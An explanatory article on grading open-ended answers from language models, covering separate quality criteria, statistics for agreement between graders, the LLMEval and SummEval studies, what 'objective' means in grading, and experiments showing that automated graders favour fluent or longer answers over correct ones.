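# Grading open-ended answers from language models: subjective and objective questions, and fluency, accuracy, logicality and informativeness as separate criteria

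## What is being graded, by whom and on what scale

Language models are programs that write text, and people often ask them for explanations, advice or summaries. The replies are called open-ended answers because they can be good in many different wordings. To compare models on such answers, researchers usually have people or other language models read and score them. Many benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models) give each answer a separate score for each named aspect of quality, or criterion. Four common criteria are fluency, which is how well the language follows the conventions of natural writing; accuracy, which is whether what the answer says is true; logicality, which is whether the reasoning is coherent; and informativeness, which is whether the answer gives enough relevant information.

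Suppose the question is "Why are there seasons?" and three models reply as follows.

- The distance answer: "The Earth is closer to the sun in July, so the northern half gets stronger sunlight in July than in January."
- The one-line answer: "Because of the tilt of the Earth's axis."
- The ungrammatical answer: "Axis of Earth lean 23 degree, when north side lean to sun it have long day, high sun, is summer, and south side have winter same time."

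The distance answer reads well but is false, since the Earth is farthest from the sun in early July. Its reasoning also fails, because a nearer sun would warm both hemispheres at once, and July is midwinter in Australia. The one-line answer is true but teaches the asker very little. The ungrammatical answer contains the most physics but is too poorly written for a teacher's handout, so whether it is better than the one-line answer depends on who is asking.

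The three replies could also be graded against an answer key, such as "The Earth's axis is tilted, so the northern half gets stronger sunlight in July than in January." No reply matches it word for word, so exact matching fails all three. Counting shared words does worse, because the only false reply, the distance answer, scores highest by far. It contains 14 of the key's 17 words, while the one-line answer contains 4 and the ungrammatical answer 2. More keys would help a little, but nobody can write down every good answer in advance. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that exact match and word overlap miss many correct answers from language models, and that a reference answer can miss a correct reply that is less specific or covers only part of a question with many answers.

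An objective question has one fixed correct answer, so anyone can check a reply against an answer key. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that simple rules can do the checking if the answer is a number or a formula. It also found that, for questions with one correct answer in words, even a small language model given the reference answer could match replies to it almost as consistently as people do. But a key covers only the final answer, and in a mathematics exam a correct result can come from invalid reasoning, as *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) notes. A subjective question has no single correct answer, so grading it requires judgment.

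### Graders and formats

Graders differ in expertise and cost. Experts know the subject or the kind of text being graded. For *SummEval*, a study of machine-written news summaries, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) recruited three people who had written about automatic summarization, two for academic conferences and one for a senior thesis. Trained raters, often students or salaried staff, may lack that background but practise with a rubric, the written instructions for what earns each score. Training can bring raters' average scores very close together. In the four sets of English school essays that Sunkavalli (2026) examined in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the average scores of each set's two trained raters differed by at most 1% of the score range.

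Crowd workers take small paid jobs through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Fabbri and colleagues admitted workers in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia who had at least 10,000 approved jobs and a 97% approval rate, and aimed to pay an average of $12 an hour. Those requirements do not test whether a worker can judge a summary. Volunteers from the public cost nothing and can take part in large numbers. *LLMEval* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had 2,186 of them, and also used onsite staff, crowd workers and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

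GPT-4 served there as an automated grader, a language model prompted or trained to score answers. The prompt usually contains the criterion, a rubric and the text to grade. The simplest method is to use the score the model writes. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, use a finer method. They average the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each as its next word, and round the result. If the model assigns 70% to "4" and 30% to "5", the weighted average is 4.3 and the score is 4.

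Graders judge answers in one of two formats. In star scoring, the grader scores each answer separately on a short scale for each criterion. In pairwise comparison, the grader reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie. Star scores show how good the grader thinks an answer is and can be averaged across questions, but they also reflect the grader's severity, meaning a steady tendency to score lower or higher than other graders. Pairwise comparison largely cancels out severity because the same grader holds both answers to the same standard, but it doesn't show whether the better answer is good.

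Pairwise comparison also takes more work. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so comparing every pair on 480 questions takes 91,200 judgments per criterion, compared with 9,600 for star scoring. The order of the two answers can also affect which one the grader chooses. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed pairs to 21 automated graders in both orders. An unbiased grader would choose the answer in a given position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was 19 points off. Showing every pair in both orders balances out this bias but doubles the number of judgments.

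### Measuring whether two graders agree

Researchers check a grader by comparing its scores with those of another grader, usually a person. The table shows how much the result of this comparison depends on the statistic used. A reference grader gives three answers 3, 4 and 5 stars out of five, and three other graders score the same answers. Real studies need far more answers, but three are few enough to check by hand.

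| Grader | Scores | Same score as reference | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Weighted kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1, 2, 3 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Swapping | 3, 5, 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Stretching | 1, 2, 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The three correlations measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation works on each score's distance from that grader's own average. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two graders' distances for answer number $i$, then

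$$r = \frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2 \, \sum b_i^2}}$$

The reference scores differ from their average by −1, 0 and +1, and the swapping grader's scores differ from theirs by −1, +1 and 0. The products of these differences add up to 1, the denominator is 2, and $r$ is 0.5. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so the stretching grader gets 1.00 on Spearman because its order is right, but 0.96 on Pearson because its spacing is uneven. Kendall's correlation, or tau, compares pairs of answers. Of the three possible pairs, the swapping grader puts two in the reference order and one in the opposite order, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. When scores contain ties, researchers use an adjusted version, tau-b.

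The strict grader's scores correlate perfectly with the reference scores, but each is exactly two stars lower. This doesn't affect how models are ranked, but it can badly distort decisions about whether an answer deserves a pass.

In Sunkavalli's audit, twelve automated graders scored 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and their Pearson correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. But Llama 3.3 70B scored on average 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 below it, a gap of 219 points between two graders with correlations of 0.50 and 0.53. On the English essays, the automated graders' averages spread over 15% to 33% of the score range. Comparing the extremes of eleven graders with the gap between two human raters exaggerates the difference, but on a like-for-like measure the automated graders still varied 8 to 15 times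 as much as the trained raters.

Counting identical scores has its own weakness, which is luck. Experts' median fluency score was the maximum, 5, for 86% of the SummEval summaries, as Haldar and colleagues found. A grader that gave every summary a 5 without reading it would therefore match the experts 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of identical scores and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each grader kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. For the grader that never reads, both are 0.86 and kappa is zero. The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a comparison with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. Norman and colleagues found a wider gap on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert verdicts. Claude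 Opus 4.6 picked the same winner as the human in 85% of cases but had a kappa of 0.49. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap, because the 85% excludes every pair that the human called a tie.

Plain kappa counts a miss by one star the same as a miss by four. The swapping grader matches the reference one time in three, which is also the chance rate, so its plain kappa is 0 even though both its misses are by one star. Weighted kappa weights each miss by its size, usually squared. The swapping grader's average squared miss is 2/3, and assigning its scores at random would give 4/3 on average, so its weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of the two, or 0.5.

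Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole pool. For the strict grader, the squared gap on every answer is 4. The average squared gap across all fifteen pairs of the six pooled scores, three from the strict grader and three from the reference, is also 4, so alpha is 0. Weighted kappa is higher, at 0.25, because it calculates chance disagreement from each grader's own mix of scores, so consistent harshness raises the expected disagreement. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce.

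Alpha is practical for open-ended answers because it works with any number of graders and with missing scores, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains, and can give partial credit when graders nearly agree. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a student-advice chatbot from 0 to 2 on whether its source documents supported its replies. Alpha was 0.89, and a kappa for several raters, which gives no partial credit, was 0.85. Alphas from different papers are not always comparable, since some researchers square the difference between two ratings (interval alpha) and others count the scores that lie between them (ordinal alpha).

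Correlation and chance-corrected agreement can have opposite signs. When the open model Gemma 3 scored the SummEval summaries for fluency, Haldar and colleagues found a tau-b of 0.25 with the experts and an alpha of −0.38. Gemma 3 put the summaries in a weakly correct order but scored most of them too low, and gave only 13% of them the same score as the experts. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, covers both order and score by reporting Pearson and Spearman correlations together with the average error in points and a kappa for the pass/fail decision.

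### LLMEval

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, ran LLMEval in 2023 to study how the choice of criteria, graders and formats affects the evaluation of language models. The first edition put 453 questions to 12 models. LLMEval's *How to Evaluate Large Language Models* lists 17 categories of question, including factual questions, reading comprehension, poetry and programming. Graders gave each answer one to three stars for each of fluency, accuracy, logicality, informativeness and harmlessness (LLMEval's *Leaderboard* describes the scale as 0 to 3). They also compared answers in pairs.

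The team first picked questions that nearly anyone could judge, but later saw this as a flaw because such questions do not cover the range of a model's knowledge. The second edition therefore tested 20 models on 480 questions from 12 academic subjects, mixing objective and subjective questions. Graders scored answers to the subjective questions on four criteria, with up to five points for accuracy and up to three each for fluency, logicality and informativeness. Altogether, the project collected 243,337 human judgments and 57,511 from GPT-4.

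In the second edition's results, which Ecosyste.ms mirrors, GPT-4 gave each of the 20 models a higher total than the human graders did, by 3.8 points out of 100 on average. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.91. GPT-4 was itself one of the 20 models and came first in both rankings.

Every system in LLMEval dates from before 2024. The list includes GPT-3.5, an early Claude and Vicuna-33B, all far weaker than current models, so the data are most informative about grading answers with fairly obvious faults. The project's successor draws on a bank of 220,000 graduate-level questions (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), and GPT-4 Turbo gives each answer one score from 0 to 3 instead of a separate score for each criterion.

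### SummEval

SummEval covers a narrower task, summarization, and grades it more carefully. Fabbri and colleagues took 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and collected one summary of each article from each of 16 systems, 1,600 in total. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The graders saw the article beside sets of five summaries in random order, and every set included the article's reference summary as a common point of comparison.

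The experts worked in two rounds. After the first, their alpha was 0.41, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49, and Fabbri and colleagues judged both figures unacceptable. In the second round, the experts reviewed scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, and alpha rose to 0.71. Because they could see one another's first-round scores during this review, part of the rise reflects conferring, and 0.71 overstates how well three experts working alone would agree.

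The crowd workers agreed with one another, but they could not replace the experts, because the Pearson correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. Three summaries of one story, about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace, illustrate the problem. The first was accurate but repeated words, ending a sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. The second was fluent but got the facts wrong. The experts gave it 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.4 on both. The third was good in every respect, and the experts gave it top marks throughout, while the crowd workers gave it between 3.4 and 3.8.

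Fluency is the only criterion that carries over directly between SummEval and LLMEval. SummEval's consistency corresponds to accuracy, but it is judged against the article rather than real-world facts, so a summary that repeats a reporter's mistake is consistent but inaccurate. Relevance is close to informativeness but also penalizes padding. *Podcast Summary Assessment* (2022) makes the same two pairings, although it defines factuality, its counterpart to consistency, as whether the information is right regardless of what the document contains. Coherence is the closest match to logicality, but only a loose one, because it concerns whether the sentences form an organized whole, and a summary can be well organized without containing any reasoning.

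The SummEval systems date from 2017 to 2019, which makes them even older than LLMEval's. Haldar and colleagues caution that these systems' summaries contain more surface errors than a current model's would. The stammering camera example is a good test of whether a grader can tell fluency from truth, but a current model would seldom produce it.

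## Subjective and objective: questions, criteria and grading procedures

People who grade answers use "objective" and "subjective" to describe questions, criteria and grading procedures. An objective question has a fixed correct answer. An objective criterion concerns something a grader can check, such as whether a date is right. An objective procedure produces the score by a rule, without anyone's judgment. A machine-marked multiple-choice test of dates is objective in all three senses, but a test can be objective in one sense and not in another.

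Definitions from language teaching mix the type of question with the way it is graded. TeachingEnglish's *Subjective test*, a glossary entry for teachers, defines subjective tests by how examiners mark them and objective tests by their questions, which have right or wrong answers "and so can be marked objectively". University of Babylon's *Objective and Subjective Testing* follows the testing specialist Hughes in calling a test objective if marking it requires no judgment from the examiner. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *AEOLLM 2*, go further and call automatic evaluation of language models "more objective" because it reduces human involvement.

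That is misleading when the automatic grader is a language model. A rule gives the same score whoever applies it, but the choice of model moved the average score on Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays by as much as 219 points out of 1,000. Scores from language models, like those from human raters, depend on the grader. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas argues in *The irreducible complexity of objectivity* (2004) that all uses of "objective" carry an endorsement, roughly "trust this result". A benchmark can therefore be called objective in one sense and be trusted as if it were objective in another. HKU Business School's *Evaluation Strategy* avoids some of this confusion by listing its graders (algorithms, language models and people) separately from its scoring scheme for closed-ended questions.

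### Where the three come apart

A question with a fixed answer can still need a rater. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, two authors independently marked GPT-4o's replies using the official answers and the relevant legal documents, with a kappa of 0.88 between them. An automated grader agreed with the human verdicts in 88.3% of cases, which works out at a kappa of 0.74. In 10.8% of cases it rejected a reply that people had accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they had rejected. Some of the rejected replies were consistent with the official answer but less specific, and how specific a reply has to be is a matter of judgment. GPT-4o scored 72% under human grading and 62% under the automated grader.

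Partial credit raises the same problem. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LLMEval, includes a question that describes the building that opened the High Renaissance and asks for its name and designer. The standard answer is the Tempietto in Rome, by Bramante. A model answered St. Peter's Basilica, by Bramante. Both parts of the question have a fixed answer, but someone must still decide how much credit to give for the right architect and the wrong building.

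The reverse case is an opinion essay scored by a rule. Suppose pupils discuss whether schools should abolish homework, and a program counts the words they share with a model essay, which concludes: "Schools should abolish homework because tired children learn little." One pupil writes, "Schools should not abolish homework because tired children learn little." Another writes, "Homework keeps pupils up late, so teachers ought to stop setting it." The first sentence contains all nine words of the model conclusion but makes no sense as an argument. The second agrees with the model conclusion but shares only one word with it. The program gives the same scores every time, but they are nearly useless for judging the pupils' arguments.

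According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, the program offers what the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call mechanical objectivity, the attempt to replace individual discretion with an invariable routine. The historian Theodore Porter adds that administrators adopted such routines where the public did not trust their experts' judgment. Word counts appeal to benchmark designers partly for the same reason, because the designers must persuade rival companies to accept a ranking. But a fixed routine cannot adjust to the peculiarities of a particular answer.

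Opinion essays also contain factual claims. Whether Australia should move its capital is open to debate, but an essay in favor of moving it "back to Sydney, the capital until 1927" contains an error, because the federal parliament sat in Melbourne before it moved to Canberra. A grader can mark that sentence wrong without taking a side on the question. So a subjective question can have an objective criterion, and a single answer can deserve a low score for accuracy and a high one for logicality.

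Agreement between graders varies by criterion even when the kind of question stays the same. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared the preferences of language models with the majority view of three experts on 100 samples. The models matched the experts in 78–84% of cases on whether a response addressed the requirements, but in only 50–66% on whether its execution was clear. Guessing between two responses would match about half the time. On the German legal cases of *BenGER*, the automated grader agreed with people most on criteria with a set structure and least on presentation and form.

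Agreement between graders also depends on the answers they grade. In *BenGER*, the correlation for the correctness of the legal result was 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.62 on solutions from language models. The criterion and the grader were the same in both cases, so the label "objective" is not enough to predict how well graders will agree.

### LLMEval's scoring scheme

LLMEval's second edition divided questions into objective and subjective. The project's description, mirrored in Ecosyste.ms' *LLMEVAL-2 Chinese large Language Model evaluation II*, gives multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions as objective examples and essay questions as subjective ones. Graders gave an objective answer up to 5 points, 3 for correctness and 2 for its explanation, and a subjective answer up to 14 points across four criteria. Zhang and colleagues dropped the first edition's harmlessness criterion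 because academic questions seldom lead to harmful answers.

The project's sample questions fit these labels loosely. The objective question asks for the equation for producing chlorine industrially. The free-text reply describes hydrogen chloride reacting with sodium hydroxide, which produces salt and water but no chlorine gas. Industry makes chlorine by passing a current through brine. The reply is fluent, and a grader needs to know some chemistry or have the correct answer to reject it. The subjective question asks how a student should learn organic chemistry, and the reply recommends learning the basics, doing experiments, reading, joining extracurricular activities and seeking advice from teachers. The scheme defines accuracy as whether the answer is correct, but it is hard to say what would make "attend lectures outside class" incorrect. In such cases, the five points for accuracy depend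 on whether the grader judges the advice to be sound.

Zhang and colleagues had both on-site staff and GPT-4 score the answers, then counted how often the two scores differed by a certain number of points.

| Question | Criterion | Maximum points | Gap between GPT-4 and people | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Correctness | 3 | 3 or more | 12.98% |
| Objective | Explanation | 2 | 1 or more | 24.98% |
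| Subjective | Accuracy | 5 | 2 or more | 37.05% |
| Subjective | Accuracy | 5 | 4 or more | 6.99% |
| Subjective | Fluency | 3 | 2 or more | 3.49% |
| Subjective | Logicality | 3 | 2 or more | 7.87% |
| Subjective | Informativeness | 3 | 2 or more | 9.97% |

### Did graders agree less on subjective questions?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that they did, comparing the 37.05% for accuracy with the 12.98% for correctness. In the text they describe both figures as gaps of more than 2 points, but in the tables they count gaps of 2 or more for accuracy and 3 or more for correctness. The maximum scores also differ. A gap of 3 on a 3-point criterion is the difference between no marks and full marks, while a gap of 2 on a 5-point criterion can be the difference between a good answer and a mediocre one.

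GPT-4's instructions offered only three levels for accuracy (completely wrong, partially correct, completely correct), even though the criterion was worth five points. The levels were almost certainly worth 1, 3 and 5. GPT-4's published averages fit a split of 176 subjective and 304 objective questions, and multiplying each of its 20 accuracy averages by 176 gives an even total, as a sum of 176 odd scores must be. If a human grader used the same levels, the smallest possible disagreement with GPT-4 was therefore 2 points.

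The largest disagreements point to a different conclusion from the one Zhang and colleagues drew. GPT-4 and people gave scores at opposite ends of the scale to 6.99% of subjective answers on accuracy and 12.98% of objective answers on correctness. But this comparison is unfair in the other direction, against objective questions, because GPT-4 could only grade those answers wrong or correct, with no middle level for smaller disagreements.

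A fairer comparison allows for the number of levels. Two graders who picked levels at random would disagree half the time with two levels and two thirds of the time with three. The 12.98% is about a quarter of its chance rate, and the 37.05% is a little over half. Relative to chance, graders seem to have disagreed about twice as much on the subjective questions as on the objective ones, compared with almost three times as much in the raw figures. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that both graders used the same levels and used each equally often.

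Across the 20 models, GPT-4 and the human graders gave nearly identical average scores for correctness, 1.86 and 1.82. For accuracy on subjective questions, GPT-4 averaged 3.65 and the human graders 3.34, so part of the extra disagreement on these questions comes from GPT-4 grading more leniently.

Agreement was not uniformly high on objective questions either. GPT-4 and people scored the explanation, which an answer key does not cover, differently in 24.98% of cases. This figure counts every disagreement, including gaps of one point, the smallest possible.

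### Why accuracy looks the least agreed

Among the criteria for subjective questions, accuracy has by far the largest figure in the table, even though it sounds the most factual. This is mostly because it is scored on a different scale. On the three-point criteria, a gap of 2 means that one grader gave one star and the other gave three, so the comparable figure for accuracy is 6.99%. By that measure, GPT-4 and people disagree most on informativeness, at 9.97%, followed by logicality, accuracy and fluency.

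The figure for fluency is low because of a ceiling effect. GPT-4's average fluency score was 2.96 out of 3, and four of the 20 models got three stars on every answer. A two-star gap could therefore hardly arise unless a person gave one star, which the instructions reserve for text with many grammar errors. People averaged 2.75, so they must have taken off a single star fairly often, but the table leaves out one-star gaps. Judging from the averages, GPT-4 and people probably disagreed by at least one star on roughly a fifth of the answers. By that estimate, they disagreed about accuracy about twice as often as about fluency, whereas the table suggests more than ten times as often.

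SummEval gives another reason not to conclude that graders agree just because their scores rarely differ by much. Haldar and colleagues compared two automated graders and the crowd workers with the experts on each criterion, and all three had negative agreement with the experts on fluency. Because nearly every summary was at the top of the scale, graders could give similar scores and still fail to identify the few badly written ones.

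Real disagreement about accuracy remains after these corrections, as one of LLMEval's own examples shows. A biology question asks what enzymes are, how they are classified and what they do in the body. GPT-4's answer named six classes, but the international classification has included a seventh, the translocases, since 2018. Every statement in the answer can be checked, yet two biologists who agree on all the facts could still score it differently, because one might count the missing class as an error and the other as an omission that belongs under informativeness.

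Other studies also show that agreement depends on how many levels the grading scale has. When *ResearchRubrics* (2025) replaced three levels of credit with two, agreement between people and automated graders rose from around 0.55 to around 0.73 on macro F1, a measure of matching verdicts that gives each level equal weight. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity. But if the levels are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two, so most of the gain could come from having fewer levels to choose from. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested three scales, one of which ran to 100, and found that automated graders matched people best on the scale from 0 to 5.

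That study also measured agreement within a panel of people and within a panel of language models. LLMEval's figures only compare people with GPT-4, so they cannot separate the two. The measure was the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when differences in scores come from the answers and not from the graders. On sentence similarity, which has fairly definite answers, people scored 0.98 and the models 0.97. On open-ended answers, agreement was only slightly lower among people but much lower among the models. People scored 0.93 and the models 0.57 on the SummEval summaries, and 0.90 and 0.63 on the chatbot answers of MT-Bench. The lowest figure for people was 0.88, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about facts that many people get wrong.

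### Objectivity as agreement

Researchers often treat grading as objective to the extent that competent graders, working separately, give the same score. Philosophers call this intersubjective agreement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity*, one person may find the weather chilly and another pleasant, yet both will read 20°C on a thermometer. The entry also suggests that such agreement can be a sign of truth, because there are countless ways to be wrong and two people who are both wrong will probably be wrong in different ways.

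This reason is weaker for grades than for temperatures, because a short scale has few possible wrong grades. Suppose two graders judge answers correct or incorrect, and each makes a mistake on 20% of them. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 64% of the answers and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%, and 94% of their shared verdicts are right. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every answer but only 80% of their verdicts are right, so their perfect agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is right than the partial agreement of the independent graders.

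Graders often make the same mistake when a misconception is common. Many adults believe that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the sun, and a panel of them would unanimously give full marks for accuracy to an answer that explained the seasons this way. Requiring competent graders rules out this panel, but then we need a way to tell who is competent. If the test is agreement with other graders, the argument is circular.

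Early physicists faced the same difficulty with thermometers. They could not check a thermometer against the true temperature, because they could only measure temperature with a thermometer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which draws on the work of Hasok Chang, they settled on air thermometers because these agreed with one another best. This gave them a reliable instrument, though not necessarily the one that best tracked the real temperature.

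Unlike the physicists, graders can often rely on someone looking up the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues had people score answers with and without a hint that gave the correct answer. Scores were on average 9.79% higher without hints, which the researchers attributed to factual errors that the graders missed. Graders without hints could agree closely with one another while all being too generous, and a measure of agreement would not detect this.

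The same paper nevertheless uses agreement as its standard for judging graders. It treats the average of several graders' scores as the truth and counts a grader's score as correct if it lies within one standard deviation of that average. If four graders give three stars for accuracy to an answer with a subtle factual error, and a fifth spots the error and gives one, the average is 2.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8. The four scores are 0.4 from the average and count as correct, while the fifth is 1.6 away and counts as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues also included GPT-4's scores in the average against which they judged GPT-4, and warned the on-site graders that they would lose part of their reward for low consistency with others. Both choices raise agreement without making the scores more accurate.

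Automated graders can share errors too. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the wording of rubrics made language models agree more with one another but no more with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that the models' consensus matched human judgment on questions with verifiable answers. On questions that call for advice, people also considered whether the asker could afford and access the suggested help, how vulnerable the asker was, and whether the reply was reassuring. The models' scores underweighted or ignored these considerations, so the models could agree by overlooking the same things.

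Whether such agreement is a defect depends on the criterion. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described truth as the opinion on which all investigators will ultimately agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* offers two readings of this: agreement may make an opinion true, or reality may eventually lead the people who investigate it to agree. Only the second reading is plausible for accuracy, since the Earth's distance from the sun in July doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

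Fluency is closer to the first reading. It resembles the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of colour, where we find out whether something is green by consulting people with normal sight in good light. Natural usage is whatever competent speakers accept, so if they all find a sentence natural, no further fact could prove them wrong. A panel of native speakers is therefore the right authority on fluency, but it has no special authority on whether an answer about enzymes is accurate.

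Informativeness depends on agreement among a narrower group, readers with the same needs. The one-line answer about the seasons may be enough for someone checking a quiz answer but far too little for a pupil who has to explain the seasons in class. Two graders who imagine different readers can both be right when one gives that answer one star and the other gives it three.

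## Why quality is divided into criteria, and the case for one overall judgment

A grader who gives an answer one overall judgment has to decide how much each aspect of it matters, usually without telling anyone. One grader may forgive bad grammar and punish a wrong date, while another does the opposite. Separate criteria bring this decision into the open, but they take longer and produce more scores, each with its own errors. The argument for using them has four premises:

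- An answer can be good in one respect and bad in another.
- Graders can tell the respects apart.
- Separate scores reveal something that a total hides.
- What they reveal is worth the extra cost and noise.

The argument depends on all four. If graders cannot tell fluency from accuracy, for example, the four scores all reflect a single impression.

### Good in one respect and bad in another

Few people would deny that an answer can be good in some ways and bad in others. The answer that explained the seasons by distance from the sun was fluent but false, and the ungrammatical answer was true. The psychologist John Carroll went further in 1966 and claimed that the criteria are independent, but the argument for separate criteria only requires that answers sometimes do well on one and badly on another. The practical question is whether overall judgments handle such answers badly.

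Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this with answers written to contain specific faults. They took 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 answer each in twelve ways, six at about 100 words and six at about 50. Each set of six had one correct answer, three with factual errors (one minor, several minor or several major), and two written as if by an English learner, one with spelling mistakes and one with grammar mistakes. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji checked every answer by hand and edited those where GPT-4 had not followed the instructions.

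Judges then compared the answers in pairs. Covering every pair in both orders on all 40 questions took 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 (an early Anthropic model) and a pool of 377 crowd workers each judged the full set. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every type of answer starts at 1000, gains points by winning and gains more by beating a highly rated opponent. The expected score of answer A against answer B is

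$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
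| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| True, with spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| True, with grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

GPT-4 rated fluent answers with major errors 90 Elo points above correct answers in broken English, which gives the fluent answers an expected score of 63%. Claude-1 had the same preference, and the crowd workers hardly distinguished the two. The experts rated the correct answers 216 points higher. GPT-4, Claude-1 and the crowd workers also preferred a 100-word answer with several minor errors to a correct 50-word answer, while the experts rated them about equally. Wu and Aji report that in its explanations, GPT-4 sometimes pointed out the factual errors but still chose the longer answer.

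Their summary, that judges favor factual errors over brevity or bad grammar, therefore fits the two models much better than it fits the experts. The experts' ratings are also the least certain, because 200 comparisons across 66 pairs of answer types is only about three per pair. The preference for length comes partly from the prompt, which listed "level of detail" among the things to assess, so a judge who finds a fuller answer with a wrong number more useful than a thin correct one has not misread the instruction.

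Wu and Aji planted the errors, so their experiment does not show how often such answers occur. But the problem also occurs without planted errors. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that automated graders gave more weight to style than to factuality and safety, and that the graders' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of world knowledge.

With only an overall judgment, it is hard to tell whether a grader rewarded extra information or extra words. In LLMEval's first edition, when one answer was at least 300 characters longer than the other, GPT-4 chose the longer one in 78.8% of comparisons and people did so in 51.4%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 has the stronger bias toward length. But people called a tie in 39.8% of these comparisons and GPT-4 in 7.6%. When they did pick a winner, each chose the longer answer 85% of the time. Longer answers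 may often be better, so this does not prove that either was biased.

To address this, Wu and Aji asked for three judgments instead of one: accuracy (factual correctness and logical consistency), helpfulness (relevance and depth), and language (clarity, grammar and tone). This reversed both of GPT-4's doubtful preferences. On accuracy, it rated true answers in broken English above fluent answers with major errors (1018 to 794), and correct 50-word answers above 100-word answers with several minor errors (1158 to 993). GPT-4 could already detect many of the errors, but it gave them too little weight in its overall judgment.

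Rating each criterion separately did not help people who had missed the errors. Crowd workers rated short correct answers at 963 for accuracy and short answers with major errors at 955. The published version, Wu and Aji (2025), also reports no significant improvement for crowd workers.

### Can graders keep the respects apart?

Raters can sometimes clearly judge the criteria separately. SummEval's experts marked the "camera camera camera" summary high for consistency and low for fluency. GPT-4's ratings for true answers in broken English were also far apart, at 1018 for accuracy and 560 for language.

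But GPT-4's language ratings also fell as the factual errors got worse, even though none of the answers was meant to contain language mistakes. Among the 100-word answers, it rated the language of the correct ones at 1415, those with one minor error at 1334, those with several minor errors at 1200 and those with several major errors at 995. With a 420-point gap, GPT-4 would be expected to prefer the language of the correct answer to that of the one with major errors about 92% of the time. It judged each criterion in a separate query, so it was not simply copying its verdict on accuracy.

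Part of the drop may be legitimate, because Wu and Aji's definition of language includes clarity and tone, and a reader could reasonably find a recommendation to take up Floga odd in tone. But one invented name seems unlikely to make a paragraph less well written, and a single minor error still lowered the score by 81 points.

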